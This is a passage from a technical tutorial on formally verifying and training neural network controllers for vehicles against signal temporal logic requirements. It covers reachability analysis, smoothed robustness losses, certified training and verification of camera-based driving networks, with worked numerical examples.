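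Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, instead use the automaton to search for an order of using several trained networks that satisfies an LTL task from every starting state. Each network steers a vehicle to one region while avoiding others. In the garage, one network would drive to the gate and another to the bay. The automaton supplies the possible next goals, and a reachability tool checks whether a network brings every trace to the goal safely. The states in which the vehicles arrive become the starting set for the next network. If a check fails, the search tries another path through the automaton. They demonstrated the method on navigation tasks for aerial vehicles.

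This division keeps each reachability problem short. It also means a failed search is not evidence that the task is impossible, because the computed sets may have been too large.

The automaton can also help with tasks that never end, such as a shuttle that must visit two stops repeatedly. If the set of states after one round trip lies inside the set of states before it, the same proof applies to every later trip. This containment plays the same role as a loop in bounded model checking, but the car doesn't have to return to exactly the same state.

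### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The methods described so far compute reachable sets forward from the initial states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the requirement and computes a score V for every state. For a fixed controller, V is the STL robustness of the trace starting from that state, or the lowest robustness of any such trace if there are disturbances. Because each starting state gets its own score, the method can handle traces that respond at different steps.

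The roadworks car from the section on bounded model checking makes a small example. It must slow to 12 m/s within two steps, and from any speed v above 10 its next speed is 0.5v + 5. The margin at one step is 12 − v. With no steps left, the score is

V₂(v) = 12 − v

and with more steps left, it is the better of the present margin and the score at the next speed:

V₁(v) = max(12 − v, V₂(0.5v + 5)) = max(12 − v, 7 − 0.5v)

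V₀(v) = max(12 − v, V₁(0.5v + 5)) = max(12 − v, 7 − 0.5v, 4.5 − 0.25v)

V₀ is zero at 18 m/s and negative above it, which matches the solver's answer. For an "always" operator, the maximum becomes a minimum. Nested operators are computed from the inside out, so the score for F[0,3] q > 12 would become part of the predicate for the outer G[0,50]. In continuous time, these step-by-step rules become the Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation.

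The calculation can also use the best command at every step instead of the network's. If the roadworks car can brake at 8 m/s², two steps reduce its speed by 16 m/s, so some controller could meet the deadline from any starting speed up to 28 m/s. A violation from a starting speed between 18 and 28 m/s is therefore the controller's fault, and above 28 m/s no controller can meet the requirement. Kochdumper and Bak report that Chen, Tam and colleagues used the Hamilton-Jacobi framework in this way to approximate the set of states from which an STL formula can be satisfied.

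For realistic models, a computer has to store V on a grid. The cruise-control loop depends on five variables: the gap, two speeds and two accelerations. With 100 grid points for each, the grid holds ten billion values per time step, and every further variable multiplies that number by 100.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, and have begun to do this for STL formulas as well. Training samples states and penalises the network wherever its scores break the step-by-step rule. This needs no grid, so the method can handle more variables.

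Verification that relies on a learned score or a learned reachable set is not sound, because either can err in both directions. For example, if the learned score is 0.3 at a state whose true score is −0.1, the program labels the state safe even though the car violates the requirement. With an over-approximated set, the only possible error is failing to prove something true.

There are two ways to repair this. The stronger is to use a verifier to show that the learned score never exceeds what the step-by-step rule allows, at any state or step. The score is then a lower bound on the true V, so a positive value again proves that the state is safe. Neural network verifiers accept this kind of one-step query, although it has to hold over the whole range of states. The weaker repair is to simulate many randomly chosen states that the learned score classifies as safe, which only bounds the probability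 of a violation.

### Choosing between the routes

The best route depends mostly on the plant model and on where the formula contains "eventually" or "or".

| Situation | Route |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear car dynamics or smooth activation functions, with mainly "always" requirements | Reachable sets |
| Violations between samples matter, or there are many formulas to check on one controller | Reachable sets |
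| Small ReLU controller, piecewise-linear plant model, and a violation seems likely | Solver search |
| ReLU controller and plant model, with traces that respond at different steps | Compilation, or reachable sets with a split starting set |
| No time limit | Induction or an invariant |
| Several controllers and a task about the order of events | Automaton with reachable sets |
| Doubt about whether any controller could meet the deadline | Hamilton-Jacobi on a simplified model |

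The routes also combine well. For the cruise-control requirement, a sensible first step is to compute reachable sets and check whether the trigger can fire, which takes a few seconds. If it can, the next step is to check that the deadline is feasible using the simple braking model. A solver can then look for a violation from the starting states that fire the trigger. If the solver times out without finding a violation or proving the requirement, the best chance of a proof is probably to compile the response and split the starting set by trigger time.

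## Training a controller with a differentiable STL loss

The methods described so far keep the network's weights fixed. If verification fails because the controller is at fault, engineers have to change the weights, and the STL robustness of simulated traces shows which way to change them. Training on robustness makes the controller more likely to satisfy the formula but doesn't prove that it does, so engineers still have to verify the trained controller.

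### The loss

In each training step, a program picks some starting states, simulates the closed loop from each one over the formula's horizon, and computes the robustness ρ of every trace. It then backpropagates through the formula, the plant model and the controller, and adjusts each weight in the direction that raises ρ. The plant model therefore has to be differentiable, at least approximately.

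The roadworks car from the section on bounded model checking has only a few weights, so one step can be done by hand. The car had to slow to 12 m/s within two steps, and it failed from a starting speed of 20 m/s. Replace the 0.5 in its controller with a weight w:

b(k) = ReLU(w·v(k) − 5),  v(k+1) = v(k) − b(k)

From 20 m/s, the final speed is

v(2) = (25 − 20w)(1 − w) + 5

At w = 0.5 this is 12.5, so ρ is −0.5, and the derivative of ρ with respect to w is 25. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step raises w by 0.025, to 0.525. The car then slows to 14.5 and 11.9 m/s, and ρ is 0.11.

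Maximising the average ρ would reward the network for improving traces that already pass. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore count positive margins at only 1% of their size. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, ignore any margin above a threshold r. Their loss is the average of

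max(0, r − ρ)

over the sampled starting states. The choice of r matters. On a driving task, 78.8% of their validation traces satisfied the rules with r = 0, and 95.7% did with r = 0.5.

The roadworks example suggests why. Suppose the sampled starting speeds go up to only 18 m/s. With r = 0, the original weight of 0.5 already gives zero loss, but the car still fails when it starts at 20 m/s. With r = 0.5, training raises w to 0.522, and the car then passes at that speed.

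Training with this loss would not improve a network on the cruise-control benchmark, because even a controller that does nothing satisfies the specification by a wide margin. The training set needs gaps small enough to activate the specification's trigger condition.

### Why the exact score trains one time step at a time

Exact robustness is computed using minima and maxima, so it always equals the margin of one predicate at one time step, called the critical time. Its derivative with respect to the state at any other time step is zero.

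With the 2-step deadline, the six-sample trace from the section on writing requirements has its critical time at step 2. Only the commands before step 2 get a gradient, because only they influenced q(2).

The critical time can also change during training. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* that a training step can improve one critical predicate but make another critical, leaving the robustness lower. Their program first tries a smaller step. If that doesn't help, it switches to a smooth version of the robustness that takes all time steps into account.

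### Smooth replacements

Two smooth replacements for the maximum of x₁, …, xₘ are common. The first is log-sum-exp:

(1/β) · log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₘ))

The second, usually called softmax, is a weighted mean:

(x₁e^(βx₁) + … + xₘe^(βxₘ)) / (e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₘ))

To get a minimum, negate the inputs and the result. Both approach the exact value as β grows.

Under log-sum-exp, each input's share of the gradient is proportional to e^(βx). For starting step 2 of the six-sample trace, the formula takes the maximum of four margins:

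| Margin | Value | Exact maximum | β = 10 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, step 2 | −0.4 | 100% | 95% | 46% |
| Response, step 4 | −0.7 | 0 | 5% | 34% |
| Response, step 3 | −1.6 | 0 | under 0.1% | 14% |
| Response, step 2 | −2.4 | 0 | under 0.1% | 6% |

With β = 1, over half of the gradient goes towards a faster recovery. But a low β distorts the score. On the driving task, Meng and Fan got 54% validation accuracy with β = 1, 95% with β = 10 and 96% with β = 100. Kapoor and colleagues describe the common compromise of starting with a low β and raising it during training.

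### Violating traces with positive scores

The log-sum-exp of m values is never below their true maximum and can exceed it by up to ln(m)/β. The difference reaches this limit when all m values are equal. For 50 samples and β = 10, the limit is 0.39.

Suppose q has to exceed 12 at some point in a 50-sample window, and the car holds it at 11.7 throughout. The true score is −0.3, but the smoothed score is +0.09. A training program that stops once all smoothed scores are positive would accept this trace.

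Softmax has the opposite problem. It never overestimates a maximum or underestimates a minimum, but it can overestimate the minimum used for "always" and so give a violated formula a positive score. If q is 0.1 m above its limit at 49 samples and 0.1 m below it at one, the true score is −0.1 and the smoothed score with β = 10 is +0.07.

A sound score can use log-sum-exp for minima and softmax for maxima, since neither overestimates the exact value. It can also use log-sum-exp for both and subtract log(m)/β from every maximum, where m is the number of values being compared. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) call the second version the sound log-sum-exp in *SparseMax-∂STL*.

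An unsound training score can't invalidate a later proof, because the verifier uses the exact formula, but it causes problems when used as a stopping test, a reported success rate or a constraint. Damera and colleagues used the smoothed score as a constraint when planning a path for a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a forbidden region. With plain log-sum-exp, the planned path cut 5.8 cm into the region even though the score satisfied the constraint. With the sound version, the path stayed 4.5 cm outside.

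The easiest protection is to compute the exact score for everything except the gradient. A high β also helps. Meng and Fan trained with β = 500 and traces of up to 26 states, so each operator could add at most 0.007.

### Long waits and SparseMax

Subtracting a constant makes log-sum-exp sound but doesn't change its gradient, which spreads over more samples as traces get longer. Suppose a car crosses a stop line by 5 cm for three samples, backs up, and waits 5 cm behind the line. Under an "always" requirement, the three samples over the line should get most of the gradient. If β is set so that the smoothing error is at most 0.2 m, those samples get 23% of the gradient when the car waits for 100 samples and 13% when it waits for 400. The rest goes to samples where the car is behind the line, as required.

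Damera and colleagues replace the exponential weights with a rule called sparsemax. For a maximum, the weight on input xᵢ is

max(0, xᵢ − θ) / γ

where γ sets the amount of smoothing and θ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. For the four margins in the table above and γ = 0.5, θ is −0.8. The trigger margin gets 80% of the gradient, the response margin at step 4 gets 20%, and the other two get exactly zero. In the stop-line example, the three bad samples get 75%, whether the car waits for 100 samples or 400.

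Each smoothed minimum or maximum is provably no greater than the exact value and at most γ/2 below it, regardless of the number of samples. These errors add up through nested operators, so the largest possible total error is known before training. Because the smoothed score never exceeds the exact score, a positive smoothed score proves that the sampled trace satisfies the formula.

The main experiment used a simulated robot arm working beside a person. The arm had to stay out of a zone until it had picked up a part. It overshot by 1 cm, spent about 0.3 s in the zone and then waited outside. The exact score was −0.05.

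| Smoothing | Score of the violating trace | Weight on samples in the zone, 10 s trace | 80 s trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Generalised mean, one setting | −0.029 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The generalised mean is an earlier smoothing method that always has the right sign but doesn't guarantee a margin.

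The extra weight on the violation speeds up the repair. On 40-second traces with the same 1 cm overshoot, the median run under sparsemax satisfied the formula after one update, compared with 17 under the sound log-sum-exp. But sparsemax underestimates robustness by more when many samples are tied, so it rejects some acceptable traces. Three of its 32 runs on 40-second traces did not meet their own constraint within 100 updates. Samples with zero weight also contribute no gradient, even if they are about to become critical.

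All of these experiments optimised a sequence of commands for one starting state. The same advantage seems likely when training a network, particularly for a car that has to wait at a junction, but Damera and colleagues didn't test this.

### Software

STLCG, by Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, was the first general library for computing STL robustness and its gradient in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It works through the trace backward, one step at a time, which is slow on a graphics processor because the hardware is built to do many calculations at once. This stepwise method also gives wrong values with softmax, because it smooths some samples repeatedly and others only once. Log-sum-exp doesn't have this problem, since applying it in stages gives the same result as applying it once.

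STLCG++, by Kapoor and colleagues, removes the step-by-step processing. For F[1,3], the program copies the trace into a table with one column for each starting time, masks every entry outside that column's window, and computes the maximum of every column at the same time. On a graphics processor, this method reduced computing time by about 85% in PyTorch and 95% in JAX, another framework, for traces of up to 512 steps.

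The tables' memory use grows with the square of the trace length, or with its cube for an "until" operator. On a CPU, the JAX version took about nine times as long as STLCG on an "until" formula.

The loss can also depend on how the library fills windows that run past the end of the trace. STLCG++ can repeat the last value or insert a large negative number. Repeating the last value makes a car that meets the requirement at the final step appear to keep meeting it afterwards. Simulating the full horizon, which is 53 steps for the cruise-control formula, avoids this problem.

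STLCG++ can also differentiate the score with respect to the ends of a time window, because it can replace the mask's sharp edges with smooth ones. An engineer could use this to find the shortest deadline a controller can meet. The optimiser shouldn't be allowed to change a deadline set by law or a safety analysis, since relaxing the requirement is often the easiest way to raise the score.

In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) guard against programming errors by defining the smoothed score and its derivative in the theorem prover Isabelle, proving the derivative correct, and generating the code automatically from those definitions. GradSTL also accepts samples at irregular intervals, which is useful for recorded driving data but unnecessary for a simulated closed loop, where the steps are regular.

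The soundness theorem for GradSTL applies only in the limit of no smoothing. Since the tool smooths with log-sum-exp, a violating trace can still score positive during training. The printed definition also compares margins with times. Suppose a gap should always stay above a limit, and it is 4 m too small half a second after the window opens. The standard score is −4, while the GradSTL score without smoothing is −0.5, which comes from the half-second delay. The sign is right, but the size of the score is no longer a distance, and a large violation early in the window may get very little gradient.

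Chevallier and colleagues tested the tool on path optimisation rather than controller training. They optimised the path of a simulated medical robot until it fetched medicine and delivered it without hitting the furniture.

### Controllers trained for driving

Meng and Fan trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons to control a car's speed near junctions. The car must not hit the car ahead, must wait at red lights, and must stop for one second at a stop sign before entering, provided it doesn't have to yield. Training used 50,000 sampled situations. On validation data, 95.7% of the traces satisfied the rules.

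With 200 samples, accuracy was 80% on the training data but 66% on the validation data. With 50,000 samples, the two accuracies were equal.

Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, did about as well on this task. Even with a backup planner that took over when the network's plan broke a rule, the controller trained with the STL loss was 1.7% less accurate than the best reinforcement-learning controller. It did better than reinforcement learning on harder tasks with ships and other robots.

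The stop-sign rule also has a loophole. Its timer runs whenever the car is within one unit of distance before the junction, whatever its speed, so a car that creeps through this zone at just under one unit per second satisfies the formula without stopping. Training on a formula makes such loopholes more dangerous, because the optimiser pushes the controller towards any behaviour that raises the score.

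Training scores the network's whole planned sequence of commands, but the car carries out only the first command before the network plans again. The car's actual trace can therefore differ from every trace that the loss measured, so a verifier has to unroll the controller with replanning after each command.

Leung and Pavone trained a controller for a simulated car-like robot with a top speed of 5 m/s. The robot had to enter a region and stay below 2 m/s there for four seconds, then drive to a goal and nearly stop, avoiding an obstacle throughout. They added 32 human demonstrations to the loss. Without the demonstrations, the network learned to pass the obstacle only on the right and failed whenever the first region was on the left.

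In 100 random trials, the trained controller succeeded 91 times. An optimiser that replanned the commands while driving succeeded 93 times but was often too slow for real-time use. Leung and Pavone then let the controller adjust its weights while driving. Whenever it predicted a violation, it took up to three gradient steps before issuing the next command, which raised its success rate to 100 out of 100.

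Such adjustments conflict with verification, because a proof about the trained network doesn't cover it once its weights change. Using both would require either a proof that covers every set of weights the adjustments can produce or a separate safety check on the controller's commands.

The same method produced a controller for a road-construction site. The car had to stay on the road, slow down near obstacles and speed up again in the goal region. Leung and Pavone trained the controller with eight demonstrations and show one successful run, but they give no success rate.

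All of these tasks depend on the past, such as how long the car has already waited. A network that takes only the current position and speed as input lacks this information. Meng and Fan add a timer to the state, Leung and Pavone use a network with memory, and Hashemi and colleagues give the network the current time step. A timer is probably the easiest to verify because it adds only one simple variable to the plant model.

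### Long horizons and evidence from other robots

The chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per time step. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.4% of its size over the 53 steps of the cruise-control formula, and if each is 1.1, it grows 156-fold. Training can still work with these changes, but over 1,000 steps the same factors scale the gradient by about 10⁻⁴⁶ and 10⁴¹, which makes it useless.

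At each update, the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues picks a small random set of time steps, including the critical time, at which the controller may respond to changes in the state. At all other steps, the method holds the command at its value from the latest simulation, so the gradient passes through the controller only a few times.

The test used a Dubins car, a simple model in which a point moves at a chosen speed and heading. The car had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal near the end of the horizon. The table shows how many updates each method needed.

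| Horizon, in steps | Ordinary gradient training | Sampled time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 6 |
| 50 | 73 | 20 |
| 100 | 152 | 204 |
| 500 | failed | 2,569 |
| 1,000 | failed | 812 |

"Failed" means no controller satisfied the formula within 8,000 updates. The 1,000-step controller took half an hour to train. These runs show that training is possible over long horizons, but they all started from a single position, so they don't show how well the controller performs from other positions.

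The method also worked on robots very different from cars. It took about seven minutes to train a controller to land a quadrotor on a moving platform over 1,500 steps. Ordinary gradients failed on this task too. In another test, a controller for a point robot succeeded in 65.4% of noisy runs when trained without noise and 94.4% when trained with it. This suggests that a car's controller should be trained from the start in a simulation that includes uncertain brakes and other drivers.

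Reinforcement learning is an alternative when no differentiable plant model exists, since it needs only a simulator. However, the program receives no feedback on whether a trace satisfied the formula until the trace ends. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits the formula into subgoals and assigns each a specific time, so the network gets a reward for each subgoal. A second part of the program searches for good times. Across five simulated environments, including a drone and a walking robot, the average task success rate was 31.6% better than that of the best competing method.

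Meng and colleagues exclude formulas that contain an "or" or an "eventually" inside an "always". The cruise-control formula contains both, so TGPO doesn't yet work for it without extra variables.

### What a low loss leaves open

A low loss describes only the traces that the program simulated. A controller can pass from every sampled starting state and still fail from one in between, as the roadworks car did above 18 m/s. Averaging the loss makes this worse, because a small group of failures barely changes the average.

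More testing tightens the bound on a controller's failure rate but does not rule out violations. Leung and Pavone's 100 successes in 100 trials support a failure rate below 3% at 95% confidence. Hashemi and colleagues ran each trained controller from 100,000 random starts and required at least 99,991 successes. Meeting that threshold shows with 99.5% confidence that the controller satisfies the formula in at least 99.98% of runs, which still allows one violation in 5,000. If each run were a braking manoeuvre and the car braked 50 times a day, it could violate the requirement once every 100 days.

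They chose a statistical test because their networks use smooth activation functions and run for more steps than the exact method in their 2023 paper can handle. Choices made before training can therefore rule out a proof afterwards. Someone who plans to verify a controller should probably start with a small ReLU network and a short horizon, even if a larger network would train more easily.

One reply to the objection is to look for failures and train on them. Leung and Pavone alternated between training and searching for starting states that lead to violations, adding those states to a fresh random sample each round. Robustness improved over five rounds, but the process isn't guaranteed to end, and the search may miss violations. If a verifier does the search and finds no violations, it can also prove that there are none.

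### Certified training

A second approach, certified training, trains the controller on the verifier's bounds. The training program computes a lower bound on the robustness of every trace that starts in a given box of states, then adjusts the controller's weights to raise that bound. A positive bound proves that every trace from the box satisfies the specification.

For the roadworks car, any w of at least 0.521 meets the requirement from all starting speeds between 18 and 20 m/s. But a tool that tracks the ranges of speed and braking separately gives a loose bound on the final speed. At w = 0.525, that bound is 14.0 m/s, whereas the true maximum is 11.9 m/s.

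Certified training with this bound raises w until the bound drops to 12 m/s, at w = 0.637. The proof then takes almost no work, but from 20 m/s the car brakes at 7.7 m/s² in the first second, when 5.4 m/s² would have been enough. The extra braking comes from the looseness of the bound, so a tighter bound makes the controller less cautious. Linear bound propagation would be exact here because the ReLU stays active, and using smaller boxes also helps.

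According to Li and colleagues' alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial, certified training made a quadrotor model five times faster to verify. Training on sets of states had an even larger effect in the robot-navigation benchmark described earlier. Neither result involves a road vehicle or a formula with a trigger and a deadline, but there is no obvious reason the approach wouldn't work for those.

The bounds get looser with every time step, so certified training over all 53 steps of the cruise-control formula would probably produce an overcautious controller or fail to converge. It seems more practical to train with the ordinary loss first and add the certified loss near the end, on short stretches or small boxes.

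### Barrier-function layers

A third reply is to add a final layer that corrects unsafe commands. The layer uses a barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states, and limits how fast this number may fall. For the requirement that q never drops below 10, the rule could be

q(k+1) − 10 ≥ 0.9 · (q(k) − 10)

If q is 11 now, it must be at least 10.9 at the next step. The layer passes on the network's command if that command satisfies the rule, and otherwise picks the closest command that does. Training can backpropagate through this layer, so the network learns to work with the corrections.

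Enforcing a deadline requires a lower limit that rises over time. If q has dropped to 9.6 and must exceed 12 within 20 steps, the layer can require q to be at least 9.725 after one step, 9.85 after two, and so on up to 12.1 after 20.

Liu, Xiao and Belta used a layer of this type, called BarrierNet, to enforce STL requirements. According to Chevallier and colleagues, the layer guarantees that the output satisfies the formula, but it supports only part of STL. It excludes the "until" operator and handles only requirements to reach or avoid circular regions.

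The guarantee also depends on the plant model and on the layer always having a command that obeys the rule. The brakes would be too weak to meet the 0.3-second deadline from the cruise-control formula, so the layer would have no valid command to choose. Brakes that respond late cause a similar problem because the command can't change the next value of q much, so the layer has to act several steps ahead.

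Verification is still useful here, but the task is easier because it involves showing that a valid command exists in every state the car can reach. For a single braking command, the correction is often the maximum of two braking values, which a ReLU verifier can handle.

### The train-verify-retrain loop

These pieces fit together in a loop:

1. **Check the requirement.** Confirm that full braking can meet the deadline and that the trigger can fire from the starting set. If not, change the requirement or the starting set before training anything.
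2. **Train.** Use a smoothed score for the gradient and include disturbances in the plant model. Stop when the exact robustness exceeds a chosen margin on every trace from a separate set of starting states. If training stalls, try demonstrations, a different initial network or a larger one.
3. **Search for violations.** Simulate many new starting states, which takes far less computing time than a proof. If any of them fail, add them to the training set and return to step 2.
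4. **Verify.** Divide the starting set into pieces and run the verifier on each, using the exact formula.
5. **Handle the pieces without a proof.** If the verifier finds a violation, replay it to rule out a false alarm. If it is real, add that state and others around it to the training set, along with fresh random samples, and return to step 2. If the verdict is unknown, split the piece or use a more precise method. Certified training is worth trying if many pieces remain unknown.
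6. **Verify everything again after retraining.** Any change to the weights invalidates the earlier proofs, including those for pieces that caused no trouble.

The loop succeeds when every piece has a proof for the same fixed set of weights. Any later change to the weights requires repeating step 4.

The retraining loop also needs a condition for giving up. Two sensible measures of progress are the share of the starting set that lacks a proof and the worst violation found. If neither improves over several rounds, more counterexamples are unlikely to help. The engineer can then change the network or shrink the starting set to the part that has a proof. If the engineer shrinks the set, another system has to control the car outside it.

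For the roadworks car, the loop of training and verification can end after one extra training step. Training on speeds up to 18 m/s with no margin leaves w at 0.5, and the verifier returns a violating trace that starts at 20 m/s. One more training step on that trace gives w = 0.525. The car then reaches a final speed of 11.9 m/s from 20 m/s, the highest allowed starting speed. Lower starting speeds give lower final speeds, so the requirement holds from every allowed start.

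That proof assumes perfect brakes. If the real brakes are 15% weaker, the car ends at 12.7 m/s and violates the requirement. Including this uncertainty in steps 2 and 4 raises w to about 0.56.

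## Checking large camera-based driving networks

The networks in the earlier sections received a few numbers, such as speed and gap. Many driving networks receive camera images instead, which adds a part to the closed loop:

s(k+1) = f( s(k), C( P(s(k), e(k)) ) )

The camera P turns the state and the surroundings e into an image, and the network C turns the image into a command. The surroundings include the weather, the colour of the lead car and everything else in view.

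The cruise-control formula stays the same, since gap and speed still belong to the state, but nobody can write down P. A red van 20 m ahead at dusk and a white car 20 m ahead in the rain produce very different pixels, so "gap below 20 m" is not a condition on an image. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that even "all images with a car 5 metres ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, know of no established way to model the range of images a system might receive.

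If a verifier checked every possible image, the property would fail for reasons unrelated to driving. Even a small 80-by-64 grey image has 5,120 pixels, and nearly every combination of their values looks like static, for which no command is right or wrong. Checking only small pixel changes to one photograph avoids this problem but leaves out changes that matter on the road, such as a different car or a lower sun.

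The other obstacle is the size of the networks. The closed-loop competition described earlier used networks with at most a thousand neurons. ResNet18, one of the steering networks discussed below, has about 11 million weights in its standard form.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces a plausible image for a given state. The generator and controller together form a single network that existing verification tools can handle because it has only a few inputs. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so they also measured how much of the range of plausible images it captures.

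Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a similar idea to steering. They recorded images and steering commands while a car drove itself around a single-lane track in the simulator CARLA. They then trained a variational autoencoder, using an encoder network to compress each image into eight numbers and a decoder network to rebuild the image from those numbers. Joining the decoder to the steering network gives a function from the eight numbers to a steering command, and alpha-beta-CROWN can bound that function's output.

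The verifier also needs a region of codes to search. For left turns, Parameshwaran and Wang encode the left-turn images, drop codes far from the average, and take the smallest convex shape that contains the rest. They can enlarge this shape slightly to include borderline cases. They then check five properties:

- On left-turn codes, the network never steers right.
- On right-turn codes, it never steers left.
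- On codes for each of three steering ranges (−0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.4), the command stays in that range.

Parameshwaran and Wang write such properties with the "always" operator of LTL, but they apply it to all images in a region rather than all steps of a trace. Each proof therefore covers only single decisions, and a network could pass all five checks and still drift off the road through a series of small errors. They leave verification of the closed loop to future work.

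On unaltered images, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all five properties for both ResNet18 and a second steering network, NvidiaNet, in under a second each. The researchers then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added blur.

| Alteration | NvidiaNet, properties proved | ResNet18, properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
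| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not tested | 5 of 5 |

NvidiaNet failed only on the range from 0.1 to 0.4. ResNet18's failures at the widest brightness range are more worrying because one of them violated the rule against steering left on a right-turn image. Verifying two of the properties directly on the pixels took about 7 to 11 times as long as searching the codes.

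These proofs assume that every image the car's camera captures has a code in the region, and that the network outputs nearly the same steering command for the rebuilt image as for the original. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%, but they can measure it only on images they have. The track images show little besides lane markings, so an image of a fallen branch would have no code.

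It is unclear where the labels come from. In one definition, the "left-turn images" are those on which the network itself steers left, which makes the first property nearly circular. The proof then mainly rules out unexpected steering on images between the known ones. However, the description of the data suggests that the labels come from the simulator's autopilot, in which case the property is a real test of the network.

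### Closing the loop with generated images

Cai and colleagues verified a whole closed loop in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. Their generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables, which represent everything the distance leaves out. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each cell safe.

Checking one time step at a time proved 390 cells safe for a controller with transformer layers but none for a convolutional one, not even for a car almost 60 m away that was barely moving. In one step of 0.05 s, such a car covers at most 1.5 cm. That takes part of its 0.6 m cell into the next one, and the method then treats the whole neighbouring cell as reachable. After about 100 steps, this phantom motion reaches the obstacle. Unrolling several steps into one large network reduces the effect. With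 three steps, the results were:

| Controller, 20 commands per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Network with transformer layers | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

Slowing the convolutional controller to 5 commands per second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of unsafe cells rose by only 4.4%. The slower rate has little downside for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, but it suits the cruise-control formula less well because a car that updates its command every 0.2 s can use up two thirds of the 0.3 s deadline before it reacts.

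The latent variables ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01. A wider range would let the generator produce more varied images but would also loosen the bounds.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so each state has exactly one image. They train the generator to prioritize the parts of the image that affect the controller's command over the background. In a CARLA braking task, this reduced the average width of the computed STL robustness range from 1.83 to 0.48.

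Their formula covers 20 steps of 0.1 s:

G[0,20](d ≥ 0) ∧ F[20,20](d ≤ 3.5)

where d is the distance to a stopped vehicle. Geng and colleagues describe this as stopping without a collision, but the formula doesn't mention speed. A car that starts 8 m away at 6 m/s and brakes at a steady 2.2 m/s² is about 0.2 m from the vehicle after 2 s, still moving at 1.6 m/s. It satisfies the formula and is about to crash. Adding "speed = 0 at step 20" would fix this.

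The controller has only about 37,000 weights, and the proof applies to the control loop with generated images. When Geng and colleagues ran the same controller on simulator images, its path differed by an average of 4.45% of the state range. A proof could include this difference as a disturbance, but it would need a proved maximum rather than an average, and nobody can establish that maximum for a real camera.

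Both papers face the same trade-off. A generator with one image per state gives tight bounds but leaves out weather and the appearance of other cars, and including them may make the bounds too loose to prove anything. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Bounding the perception error

Many driving systems first use the image to estimate quantities such as the gap, then pass the estimates to a controller. For these systems, the engineer can leave images out of the proof and assume only that each estimate is within some distance of the true value.

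*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the backward calculation described earlier. The controller receives s + e instead of the true state s, and the calculation assumes the most harmful error e within the bound at every moment. If the controller is a neural network, alpha-beta-CROWN first bounds the commands it can give for any allowed error. Using these bounds makes the result more conservative but keeps it sound.

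In Lin and colleagues' main example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on simulator images and tried bounds that covered larger and larger shares of them. They proved the aircraft safe with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds covering 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller, although other settings of the controller's two gains remained safe.

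If a car's perception error also stayed within the bound on 99.68% of images, and errors were independent, about 16% of 53-step cruise-control runs would contain at least one error outside the bound. Real errors come in clusters, because glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next, so probably fewer runs would be affected, each with several bad images. An error outside the bound doesn't necessarily cause a violation of the specification, but the proof no longer applies to that run.

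The guarantee therefore depends on the error bound. Lin and colleagues note that a large enough bound covers every error but makes the result more cautious. No test can show how large the bound must be. A network that fails to detect the lead car may report an empty road, and no useful bound on the gap covers that error.

For the cruise-control formula, the error also affects timing. Suppose the estimate of q can be 1 m too high. A controller that starts braking when the estimate drops below 10 may not act until the true value is 9. The time q takes to fall from 10 to 9 counts against the deadline. The controller may also stop braking too early, because the true value may be only 11 when the estimate passes 12. It should therefore start braking at an estimate of 11 and continue until 13.

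A network that maps pixels straight to steering or braking commands produces no state estimate whose error could be bounded. The engineer could instead measure how far its commands differ from those of a small state-based controller, then verify the small controller with errors up to that size added to every command. This measurement also covers only a finite set of images, so the difference could be larger on others.

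### Searching for failures in simulation

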